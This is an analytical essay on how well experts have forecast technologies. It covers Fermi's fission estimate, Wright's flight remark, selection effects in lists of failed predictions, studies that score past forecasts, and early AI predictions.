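The figure of 10% comes from a conversation that Ord recounts in a note. Rabi, who was there, objected to the word "remote" but not to Fermi's number. He said that such a chance is hardly remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that if he had pneumonia and his doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying, he would get excited about it. His grounds were much the same as those for Price's rule about dangerous failures.

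Fermi could have estimated the probability badly, for example by believing 10% when the evidence available to him supported 50%, or communicated it badly, by saying "remote" to people who would take it to mean one in a thousand. Aird thinks Fermi clearly communicated badly, since most people would hear "remote possibility" as far less than 10%, but made at most a modest error in estimation.

Readers disagreed about how much this distinction matters. One wrote that learning of the 10% had changed how they saw the incident. Another replied that a listener misled by the word "remote" is still misled, whatever number the speaker had in mind. If experts who privately believe 10% have reasons to say "remote" in public, nobody can tell from their statements whether a breakthrough is close. The second reader also called the number a distraction, because Fermi had thought a chain reaction was probably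 impossible and so clearly lacked most of the information he needed. This reader also cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The reader wrote that things would look very different if everyone knew such remarks meant a 10% chance of AGI, but that experts asked for a number would probably give one far below 10%.

The reply about misled listeners is correct but incomplete. Aird is also right that the two failures need different remedies. In 1939, a single question was enough to clear up the miscommunication, but asking for a number is less useful when the expert's estimate is bad. Aird worries that a precise but wrong figure could stick in people's minds more firmly than a vague word would.

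Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years away. This would be a much worse forecast than the 10%, but Yudkowsky says he did not keep the source. Until someone finds the source, the recollection should not count for much.

### Wright's fifty years

Everything Ord and Yudkowsky report about Wilbur Wright's prediction comes from Wright himself. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, he confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901, two years before they flew, that "men would not fly for 50 years".

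Aird offers three reasons for doubt. Wright may have invented the story to make his achievement sound more remarkable, or, after seven years, he may have remembered the remark as more dramatic than it was. He may also have said it as a complaint at a bad moment rather than as a forecast. A commenter objected that Aird was only speculating, without evidence that the usual reading was wrong. The commenter is right, but the evidence for the usual reading is also thin, because it is one man's recollection in a speech about his own success.

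If the story is true but Wright was only venting, it still fits Yudkowsky's argument fairly well, because Yudkowsky is describing how a problem feels to the people working on it. Even if Wright meant it, the story has little to do with Ord's warning about confident public denials by eminent scientists, because Wright was talking privately to his brother and nobody else had reason to rely on what he said.

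On public denials, Ord refers to a "staggering list" of scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away, but names none of them. Yudkowsky links to a list of quotations that gives no sources. Aird looked up the first and last entries. The first seemed genuine, but for the last he found only other pages repeating the quotation without a source. Aird expects that many such denials did exist, but would not be surprised if a large share of the famous ones were made up. Pickering's essay does not belong on such a list, because he accepted that aeroplanes could fly.

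### Wartime secrecy

Yudkowsky observes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird objects that governments had kept the work secret.

Atomic bomb research was extremely secret. Brown's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* describes Chadwick as a member of Britain's secret Maud Committee when he realised in 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. In the United States, most people who worked on the Manhattan Project did not know what it was for. Harry Truman learned about it only when he became president, though he had been vice president for less than three months. However, Aird notes that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes, and that Soviet leaders knew about the German and American ones.

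Physicists had tried to keep quiet before the war, with little success. On 27 January 1939 Dunning wrote that his group at Columbia had agreed to keep its results "rigorously quiet" because of what they might mean internationally. But Bohr and Fermi had announced the discovery of fission at a conference in Washington the day before. Badash and colleagues point out that scientists can censor themselves only if the whole community cooperates.

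Secrecy explains why the public did not see the bomb coming between 1941 and 1945, but not why fission surprised the experts. Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium in the mid-1930s, and laboratories in Berlin and Paris followed. They published their results, but for years they mistook the products of split uranium for new, heavier elements. When Frisch explained the discovery to Bohr, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

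At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer heard from his colleague Luis Alvarez that uranium had been split, and promptly gave a theoretical proof that this was impossible. A few hours later he saw the pulses from splitting uranium on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that the reaction should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs. Open research let him correct his mistake within a day, but years of published experiments had not helped him or anyone else predict the discovery.

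## Work out what a list of failed predictions can prove

Even if Rutherford, Fermi and Wright had each flatly and publicly ruled out something that arrived a few years later, as the stories say, those would still be only a handful of all the predictions anyone has made about technology. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird counts four cases, because he treats the wider development of nuclear weapons as a separate one. He thinks the small number matters less than how Ord and Yudkowsky ended up with these four and not others.

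### How a search fills a list

Small samples can teach a lot. In an example that a commenter on Aird's post borrowed from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, someone with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a great deal by weighing one, because it shows whether to think in grams or in hundreds of grams. But the jelly baby has to be picked from the packet at random. If a friend searched the packet for misshapen ones and found four, those four wouldn't show how common misshapen ones are.

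Aird guesses that Ord and Yudkowsky found their cases much as the friend did. They may have searched for failed forecasts, known of some from earlier searches, or remembered many forecasts and mentioned the ones that suited their point. Each of these methods produces a selection effect, a distortion caused by picking cases because they are striking.

Suppose experts have made 1,000 forecasts that some technology is far off. If experts are wrong 1% of the time, about 10 of these forecasts failed. If they are wrong half the time, about 500 did. A writer looking for four failures will almost surely find them either way, so a list of four doesn't show which error rate is right. If four forecasts drawn at random had all failed, that would be strong evidence that the error rate is well above 1%.

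| Invented case | Chance if experts are wrong 1% of the time | Chance if experts are wrong 50% of the time | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search of all 1,000 forecasts finds at least four failures | 99% | Almost 100% | About 1.01 |
| Four random draws are all failures | 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million | 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16 | About 6 million |

Someone who began by thinking the two error rates were equally likely would still think so after the search, but would be almost certain of the higher rate after the random draws. Aird makes the same comparison in a footnote, using experts who are right 99% of the time and experts who are right 1% of the time.

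But the search is this uninformative only if there are many failures to find. Suppose that just one failure in ten makes a good enough story to repeat. Experts who are wrong 1% of the time would then produce about one good story among the 1,000 forecasts, and the chance of finding four would be only 2%. The likelihood ratio rises to about 50, which is strong evidence that experts do badly. With 10,000 forecasts it falls back to about 1. Aird's argument therefore depends on the number of forecasts, which nobody has counted. Two centuries of lectures and newspapers surely contain more than 1,000, so he is probably right.

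Aird also wonders whether Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell keep using the same stories because clear failures are hard to find. If two writers each picked four failures at random from 500, they would share at least one only about 3% of the time. If there were only ten to pick from, they would share at least one 93% of the time. But writers read one another, and Aird suspects that Ord took his cases from Yudkowsky, so the overlap is very weak evidence that clear failures are rare.

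People who check the stories can also introduce bias. Another commenter doubted that these four cases are any more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and complained that there are too many ways to excuse a failure. One forecast was private, for example, and another was badly phrased. If checkers throw out every failed forecast that has a flaw but don't examine the successes as closely, experts will look better than they are. Writers and checkers could both avoid this by deciding which forecasts count before they know how any of them turned out, as researchers who score forecasts in bulk try to do.

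### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo pointed out that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. Suppose only 100 technologies have ever been as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and both of those took almost the whole world by surprise. Then at least 2% of the most important technologies did so, whatever happened with the other 98. Kokotajlo thought both might even be in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10%.

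This is a good reply, because even an exhaustive search can't find more surprises than the set contains. Aird said he hadn't thought of it and would have included it if he had. He added that Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes seem to make a claim about technology forecasts in general, which the reply doesn't support.

But the 2% is a lower bound on surprise, which isn't the same as expert error. Wartime secrecy accounts for much of the public's surprise at the bomb. Someone deciding whether to believe an expert who says a technology is far off needs to know how often experts have said this about important technologies and been wrong. The bomb counts here because most nuclear physicists expected it to arrive a generation later than it did.

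The list of 100 also contains only technologies that arrived. Nuclear fusion power stations aren't on it because nobody has built one. So the 2% is the chance that an important technology will surprise nearly everyone *if* it arrives. If a forecaster gave AGI, for example, a 30% chance of arriving within twenty years, the 2% floor would imply only that AGI has at least a 0.6% chance of arriving in that time as a complete surprise.

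The 10% version is shakier because it depends so much on who draws up the list. Flight and the bomb may come to mind partly because they arrived dramatically, and someone who thought first of sewers, refrigeration and fertiliser might leave one of them out. A floor of 2% is still far above what Price's rule would allow if the surprise could kill everyone, but it is little help in judging whether one is coming.

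### What one refuted denial rules out

The commenter with the jelly babies also argued that finding an expert who confidently says something is very far off, when it is only days or months away, is so surprising that it narrows down which theories make sense.

Even a failure found by deliberate searching can be strong evidence against very low error rates. Suppose confident denials by experts fail only once in a million times. Among 1,000 denials, there would then be only a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. If denials fail 1% of the time, the search is practically certain to find one. A single real failure therefore favours the 1% rate by about 1,000 to 1, even though somebody went looking for it. More generally, searching through *N* forecasts can discredit error rates far below 1/*N*, but it does little to distinguish between higher rates, since all of them would leave something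 to find.

Aird accepts this. He thinks the famous cases should hardly change most people's views, except for those who start from "Experts are almost certainly right", which he suspects is many people's unspoken assumption. Even for them, the effect depends on what they mean by "almost". Anyone who trusts experts completely has to give that up, but the four stories are consistent with experts being right 99 times in 100.

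The one case also has to be a real forecast. Oppenheimer's proof that uranium could not split lasted only a few hours, but he was disputing an experiment that others had already done. Bohr's 1936 remark about practical nuclear energy was a forecast, and fission was discovered less than three years later. That took years rather than months, but it is enough to refute the claim that such statements never fail.

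### Promises that failed too

The researcher Luke Muehlhauser, whom Aird quotes, complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with supporters listing forecasts that came true and skeptics listing ones that failed. A critic who thinks experts are too optimistic about breakthroughs can also find enough examples to fill a list.

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun by joining light nuclei and releasing energy, would probably go at the top of a list of failed predictions. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha chaired a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. *Fusion history beyond the fiascos* (Jacquinot, 2009) quotes his prediction that within two decades someone would find a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". According to Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955), he went further and promised useful electric power by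 1975. When other scientists called this optimistic, he insisted that he was being conservative.

Others made similar predictions after him. Amasa Bishop, who directed the American programme, thought that with hard work and some luck it was reasonable to hope for a power-producing device "within the next decade or two", according to ITER's *When fusion was almost there*. A 1968 magazine headline read "Power within 30 years", according to Science News's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* (2018). In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, the US Congress set a national goal of running a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. None of this has happened. Fusion for Energy, the European Union's fusion agency, reports in its survey *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) that no device combines the performance, duration and engineering needed for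 practical electricity. Many developers now aim for the 2030s or early 2040s, but the agency warns that many of these dates have had no independent check.

There were also sceptics, and they were right. In 1955 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project unless there was an unforeseen breakthrough. Three years later, as Jacquinot notes, Edward Teller compared the state of the field to that of flying "about 100 years ago". He thought fusion power might be too expensive to exploit before the end of the twentieth century. People rarely mention these predictions when they discuss forecasting, because an expert correctly saying that something is far off makes a dull story.

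In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that predicted how many years away fusion power was, and fitted curves to the numbers to estimate how the predictions had changed. By their estimate, the predicted wait for the first plant was 19.3 years around 1993, 28.3 around 2003, 27.8 around 2013, and 17.8 by 2023. The 1993 figure would have put the first plant in about 2012.

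If forecasts of the first fusion plant pointed to a fixed date, the predicted wait would shrink by ten years every decade. Using the simplest fit, Takeda and colleagues found that it shrank by about two and a half years per decade, a trend too weak to distinguish from no trend. They present this as an answer to the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away, but it is weak evidence against the joke. They also could not design a systematic search for forecasts, and they counted jokes as estimates. They recorded one writer's complaint that fusion had been fifty years away since he was a boy as a forecast of fifty years.

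Some failed predictions come true only a little late. In December 2022 American scientists announced the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target holding the fuel. The Long Now Foundation's *A Fusion Breakthrough, a Lesson on the Pace of Progress* records that the inventor Danny Hillis had predicted in 2010 that this would happen by the end of 2020. He was wrong by two years, though fusion power stations were still a long way off.

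Molecular assemblers are machines that would build things by joining molecules one at a time. K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous, and in 1993 he wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". Elon University, which collects old predictions, records that he expected devices to shrink to molecular size and a million 1993 supercomputers to fit in a pocket. Chips kept shrinking, but no phone in 2015 came close to that much computing power, and molecular assemblers still don't exist.

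Yudkowsky made a bolder forecast than Drexler's. Until at least 1999, when he was about twenty, he argued that transformative nanotechnology would probably appear suddenly, "no later than 2010", and kill everyone by default. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) includes this forecast in its criticism of his record. Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and it would be unfair to hold a twenty-year-old's essays against his later arguments. But the forecast shows that someone who worries about breakthroughs coming without warning can also predict one that doesn't happen.

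The chemist Richard Smalley, another eminent sceptic who has not been refuted, argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler Smalley Debate* describes his objections, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. Roughly, the tools would be too bulky to work among individual atoms, and the atoms would stick to them. Nobody has built an assembler in the twenty-five years since, which is consistent with his view, but also with the view that standard physics allows assemblers and nobody has worked out how to build one.

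In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later, there is still no licensed HIV vaccine. But people tend to forget that she spoke only of testing, and the first American trial began in 1987.

Nearly all of these promises have an excuse of this kind. Bishop's promise was conditional on luck. Congress set a goal rather than making a prediction, and it left the funding to later laws. The Physics Today report *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980) adds that the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious. A reader who accepts these excuses should be just as lenient with Fermi's "remote possibility".

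| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1936: practical nuclear energy looks ever more remote | Fermi's reactor ran in 1942 | Too pessimistic |
| Fermi, 1939: 10% chance of a chain reaction | Fermi's reactor ran in 1942 | Too pessimistic, or unlucky |
| Bush, 1945: a 3,000-mile atomic rocket is "impossible for many years" | The Soviet Union had one by 1957 | Too pessimistic, if twelve years is not "many" |
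| Bhabha, 1955: fusion electricity by 1975 | Nobody has sold any | Too optimistic |
| Teller, 1958: fusion may not pay before 2000 | It did not | None |
| Congress, 1980: a fusion demonstration plant around 2000 | Nobody built one | Too optimistic, if a goal counts |
| Heckler, 1984: an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years | A trial began in 1987, and there is still no licensed vaccine | Slightly too optimistic |
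| Drexler, 1993: molecular-scale computing around 2015 | It has not arrived | Too optimistic |

Somebody searched for the broken promises too, so counting the rows can't show how common such promises are or whether optimists do worse. The broken promises do refute any claim that experts err only by being too cautious.

### What distrust of experts implies

A column in InnovationAus cites a physicist's mistaken dismissal of solar power and the repeatedly postponed date for fusion, and concludes that nobody should put too much faith in any technology forecast. Many readers of famous failed predictions reach the same view, but also infer that because experts were wrong when they said flight was far off, AGI must be near when experts say it is far off.

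Some invented numbers show what is wrong with that step. Suppose a forecaster thinks, before asking anyone, that there is a 5% chance of some technology arriving within five years. She then asks an expert who says "far off" out of habit. He would say it 80% of the time if the technology were within five years and 90% of the time if it were not. He says it, and her new estimate is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

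His denial was almost worthless, so she ends up almost where she began. The same sum gives the results for other experts:

| Invented expert | Says "far off" when it is near | Says "far off" when it is not | Her estimate after he says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 5% | 95% | 0.3% |
| Speaks mostly from habit | 80% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Knows nothing | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| More often wrong than right about what is near | 90% | 80% | 5.6% |

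A forecaster who learns that an expert she thought reliable is unreliable would have to raise her estimate from 0.3% to 4.5%, but this only returns her to roughly the 5% she started with. To go above that, she would need experts who say "far off" more often when the breakthrough is near than when it isn't, and even the expert in the bottom row, who does this, barely raises her estimate. A history of failed denials can't make a breakthrough likely unless the base rate was already high, and a list of failures doesn't supply a base rate.

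The same calculation applies to enthusiasts. If a fusion company would say "soon" 90% of the time when success was near and 80% of the time when it wasn't, hearing "soon" from the company would raise her estimate only from 5% to 5.6%. An unexpected answer is stronger evidence. If the expert who speaks mostly from habit said "soon" for once, her estimate would nearly double, to 9.5%, because he would be twice as likely to say it when success was near as when it wasn't.

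So failed predictions show that forecast dates can be either too early or too late. Even if the two errors are equally common, one can do more harm than the other when people act on the predictions. People who believed Bhabha risked disappointment and some research money. If the American government had believed the physicists who thought a bomb was a generation away, and Germany had built one first, the consequences would have been far worse.

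Even so, heeding some warnings would mean giving up a lot. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* calling for limits on dangerous technologies and on the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, Ball recalls it as part of a time when nanotechnology seemed about to change everything. Smalley worried that such talk would make his field lose public support. If governments had taken Joy's advice about nanotechnology, they would have given up a good deal of ordinary chemistry and materials science to guard against machines that nobody has yet built.

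## Score past technology forecasts as a whole

Scoring a whole set of old forecasts, including the dull ones, is a fairer test than looking only for blunders or broken promises. Several groups have done this for technology. Between 14% and 76% of the forecasts came true, depending on the study, and much of that gap comes from differences in the scoring rules.

### Four scored collections

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous books of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002) checked how many had arrived in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the method in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Eight experts graded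 each forecast from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, and 3 one that had not happened yet but might. A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. Business use of computers was among the best-graded forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

Under that pass mark, a forecast could fail even when most judges thought it had come true. If seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and it failed. A forecast with four 1s and four 3s would have passed, with an average of 2. Muehlhauser guesses that averaging the grades made little difference to the overall result.

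In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked about 300 technology forecasts, in work that began as a project for the US Defense Department. They judged the forecasts by date instead of grading them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened from 1997 to 2003.

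Carie Mullins, a member of that team, later applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more. Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for the work. Muehlhauser chose the documents for their seriousness and registered the plan in advance, which helps reduce the selection effect. The forecasts concern population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology, and her team could establish what had happened for 435 of them.

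In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Nearly all the forecasts were for 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged them. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or used it in operations, even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit.

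| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average grade of 2 or lower from eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Event within 30% of the forecast's length around the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, of which 128 on technology | The same | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
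| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | The technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The military forecasters may have been better than the others, but they were also judged by an easier rule. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success even if the weapon appeared fifteen years early, which would be a failure under the 30% rule. They also required only a single working system anywhere, even if no army ever bought it in quantity. Their scoring was harsh in one respect, because they removed the forecasters' caveats and turned "possible, if research goes well" into "will be available".

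Some forecasts in the collection also contradict each other. Two of the sources expected combat aircraft to carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, while a third expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Someone reading all five sources in 2000 would have had to decide which to believe, and a high average score for the collection would not have helped.

Kott and Perconti also give a figure of 89% under a looser standard, which counts a forecast as accurate if it pointed to a direction in which research had advanced and was still active. This standard is too loose to be very useful. Bhabha's 1955 promise of fusion electricity by 1975 would meet it, because fusion research has advanced and governments still fund it. Kott and Perconti restated their results for the NATO Defense College in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), where they put the accuracy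 at 76% or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

Kott and Perconti's finding is compatible with a less flattering account of military forecasting. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* traces overoptimism in American weapons buying to a "can-do" culture, rivalry between the services and programme managers who exaggerate to win money. Those managers make promises about what a weapon will do and when troops will have it, whereas Kott and Perconti asked only whether it existed.

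### One forecast with three verdicts

A 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asks whether this meant vaccines against several common diseases or one vaccine that protects against nearly everything.

There are also two reasonable ways to score the forecast. Kott and Perconti would check whether what it predicted existed by 2000, while Mullins checks whether it first arrived close to 2000. The forecast looked 36 years ahead, so the 30% rule allows about eleven years either way.

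| Meaning of "general immunization" | Did it exist by 2000? | Did it first arrive between about 1989 and 2011? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines against several common bacteria and viruses | Yes, a hit | No, it came decades earlier, so the forecast was too pessimistic |
| One vaccine against nearly all of them | No, too optimistic | No, too optimistic |

So the same sentence can count as correct, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Under the reading that makes it correct, the forecasters would have been predicting something they already had, because vaccines against particular diseases had been available since the early 1900s. For this reason, Mullins's researchers suspected that they were misreading the forecast.

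More precise forecasts can run into the same trouble. Open Philanthropy was disappointed with the study it had funded, partly because Mullins had treated nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women registered as employed in 1990 at 55.2%. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss, but the forecast failed because the share had already reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted window. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that would make up America's deep-space stations in 1985. It failed by thirteen years because those antennas were already in place in 1972.

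### Distance and method

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years. Among Mullins's long-range forecasts, however, the success rate was almost the same at every length. It was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer ones. The 30% rule helps explain this, because it allows longer forecasts a larger error. A ten-year forecast can be off by three years in either direction, and a thirty-year forecast by nine. If both had to be within three years of the right date, the longer forecasts would presumably succeed much less often.

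The success rate for long-range technology forecasts was 14% in one study and 37% in another, although both used the same rule. The reason is unclear, but the choice of documents may have mattered a good deal. In two NASA reports in Mullins's collection, 34 of 65 forecasts counted as successes, and NASA did much of the work in the field it was forecasting.

The choice of documents also weakens the evidence for the best-known result of these studies, that extending measured trends works better than asking experts. In Mullins's data, 48% of forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, against 16% of those from expert opinion. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study that included the immunization forecast, and half of the 38 successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA report. Without that report, trend forecasts succeeded 37% of the time (19 of 52), about as often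 as forecasts from formal models. The advantage of trends may be real, since Fye and colleagues also found that method mattered, but Mullins was partly comparing a NASA report whose forecasts did well with a RAND study whose forecasts did badly.

She also compared each method with random guessing, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time. Her calculation imagined someone picking a date at random from the next 36 years for an event that might come at any time in a span of 59 years. She concludes that every method beat guessing. Trends, models and scenarios did so by clear margins, but the conclusion doesn't follow for expert opinion, which scored 17% after she removed a few extreme cases. Her test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and because 17% from 58 forecasts wasn't low enough to show that, she took expert opinion to be better. Muehlhauser doesn't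 find the 21% figure convincing either. Many of the forecasts weren't about dates, such as one that the world would have fewer than seven billion people in 2000, so picking a date at random isn't a sensible comparison for them.

### Too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasters named dates that were too early about as often as dates that were too late, and Mullins found the same in her wider collection of forecasts. If this held for technology in general, it would be evidence against both Clarke's view that experts are too timid and the view of hype's critics that they are too eager.

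Nobody can calculate how late an event is until it happens. Mullins's comparison of early and late errors covers 236 of her 435 forecasts, and most of the others had not come true when she checked. Suppose one invention arrives five years early, a second arrives five years late, and a third never arrives. The measured errors cancel out, although the forecaster was too optimistic about two of the three. If the collection had included fusion power stations, they would have counted as failures but added nothing to the average delay.

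The same problem affects the one group of forecasts that seems to show experts being too pessimistic. Nineteen of the expert forecasts had come true with errors small enough to include, and those events arrived on average about six years earlier than predicted. That average leaves out the more than half of the 61 expert forecasts that had not come true, and the scoring rule counts anything that already existed in 1964 as a very early arrival. For example, the RAND experts had predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942. Mullins excluded errors as large as that one, but smaller errors of the same kind may have stayed in.

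### Confidence, difficulty and effort

Even if everyone agrees about what happened, a count of hits can't show whether forecasters were well calibrated unless they gave probabilities. Muehlhauser found that old long-range forecasts rarely included numerical probabilities and often didn't describe likelihood in words either.

Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that for each of their hundred innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser says they may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or they may have thought that most had a "great likelihood" of arriving, which might mean anything from 65% to 90%. He prefers the first reading because the book goes on to list 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money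 bets, give or take a factor of five. That works out at chances between 17% and 83%, so the main hundred should have been above 83%.

This reads a lot into a loose phrase, but the choice between the readings turns out not to matter much. If they gave all hundred a 90% chance and 45 arrived, their Brier score would be

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

If they gave all of them only 65%, the score would be about 0.29. Either way, their overconfidence earned them a worse score than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

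That still doesn't show whether they knew more about the future than other people did in 1967. To find out, we would need a baseline, such as a 1967 poll asking educated people about the same hundred innovations, or a simple extension of existing trends. A score of 45 was remarkable if the public would have expected only 10 of the innovations, but poor if it would have expected 60. Nobody took such a poll. Without a baseline, a forecaster can also look good by choosing easy questions. Muehlhauser's example is a forecast that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years.

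The forecasters may not have been trying very hard to be right, either. Kahn and Wiener said they were not attempting to "predict" any particular part of the future, though their book is full of statements that look like predictions. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who made or funded the most prominent long-range studies ever checked them afterward, and few studies had forecasters compete on the same questions. A poor record under these conditions is a reason to distrust old futurism, but it is weaker evidence about how well careful forecasters could do if they expected to be scored.

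These gaps make it easy to disagree about individual futurists' records. In his 2022 essay "The track record of futurists seems … fine", Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, drew on the research group Arb's scores for forecasts by Clarke and two other science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. The software engineer Dan Luu also reviewed futurists' records and took a more negative view. Part of the difficulty is deciding what a writer was predicting. Heinlein, for example, mentioned mass space travel only in passing while discussing retirement on the Moon, so people checking his record had to guess whether he meant it as a forecast.

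It also matters who scores the forecasts. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions and claimed that 78% were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. Few forecasters score that well, which may be partly because other people usually grade them.

### Steady improvement and breakthroughs

The most consistent finding in these studies is that some technologies are easier to forecast than others. In Albright's study, about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication succeeded, compared with less than half in each of the other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but their data didn't explain why.

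Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming cheaper and more capable in 1967, and kept doing so. Forecasters who extended the trend did well without foreseeing any particular invention. Kott and Perconti consider the reasons for the results in their own data far from obvious, but sensors and communications were on similar trends in the 1990s, so the same explanation probably applies. It would not apply to a technology with no trend to extend. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that forecasters who rely only on historical data will give too much weight to gradual change.

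These studies mostly measure steady change. Nearly a third of Mullins's forecasts are about population, and many of the others are about quantities such as economic output, fuel efficiency or the speed of a data link. Kott and Perconti's list is mostly new combinations of things that existed in the 1990s, such as drones with laser designators. These forecasts could fail, but few depended on a discovery that nobody yet knew how to make.

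Kahn and Wiener's list does include some forecasts of real breakthroughs. The clearest of these, that people could be put into hibernation for months, failed because it needed discoveries that nobody has made. But checking a list of expected inventions can reveal only excess optimism. It can't reveal the mistake that worries Yudkowsky and Ord, because the list leaves out inventions that forecasters dismissed or never thought of.

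A forecaster's accuracy doesn't account for the inventions she failed to predict. Suppose she names ten inventions and eight of them arrive, so her accuracy is 80%. If forty other important inventions arrive in the same period, she predicted only eight of the 48, or 17%. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their study and of the literature on technology forecasting.

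A large set of *denials*, forecasts that something would not arrive by a certain date, would bear most directly on the dispute, but the scored collections contain only a few. One in Mullins's data correctly predicted that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Kott and Perconti also describe a study of mental health care by Parente and Anderson-Parente, in which forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine developments would happen within thirty years and nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, but nine denials about one field are too few to give a failure rate.

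A study could do better with a random sample of only a hundred confident denials by experts, each with a date, but so far nobody seems to have collected them. If 1% of such denials failed, a sample that size would contain four or more failures only about 2% of the time, compared with about 74% of the time if 5% failed.

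## Score past forecasts about AI

People have been predicting human-level AI for about seventy years. Most researchers think it has not arrived. If they are right, every forecast whose date has passed was wrong, and the rest can't be scored yet. Forecasts of smaller goals, such as writing a school essay, are a fairer test because AI has achieved some of them.

### Early promises

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would "be the world's chess champion" within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

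Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reread the original texts and concluded that later writers exaggerate some of the hype. He doubts that Simon's 1960 remark was about human-level AI, because Simon went on to list work that people would keep, such as manual jobs in rough surroundings. This reading seems too generous, because Simon was applying the economic idea of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines' lead is smallest, even if machines could do every job better. He still claimed that machines would be technically capable of doing every job by 1980.

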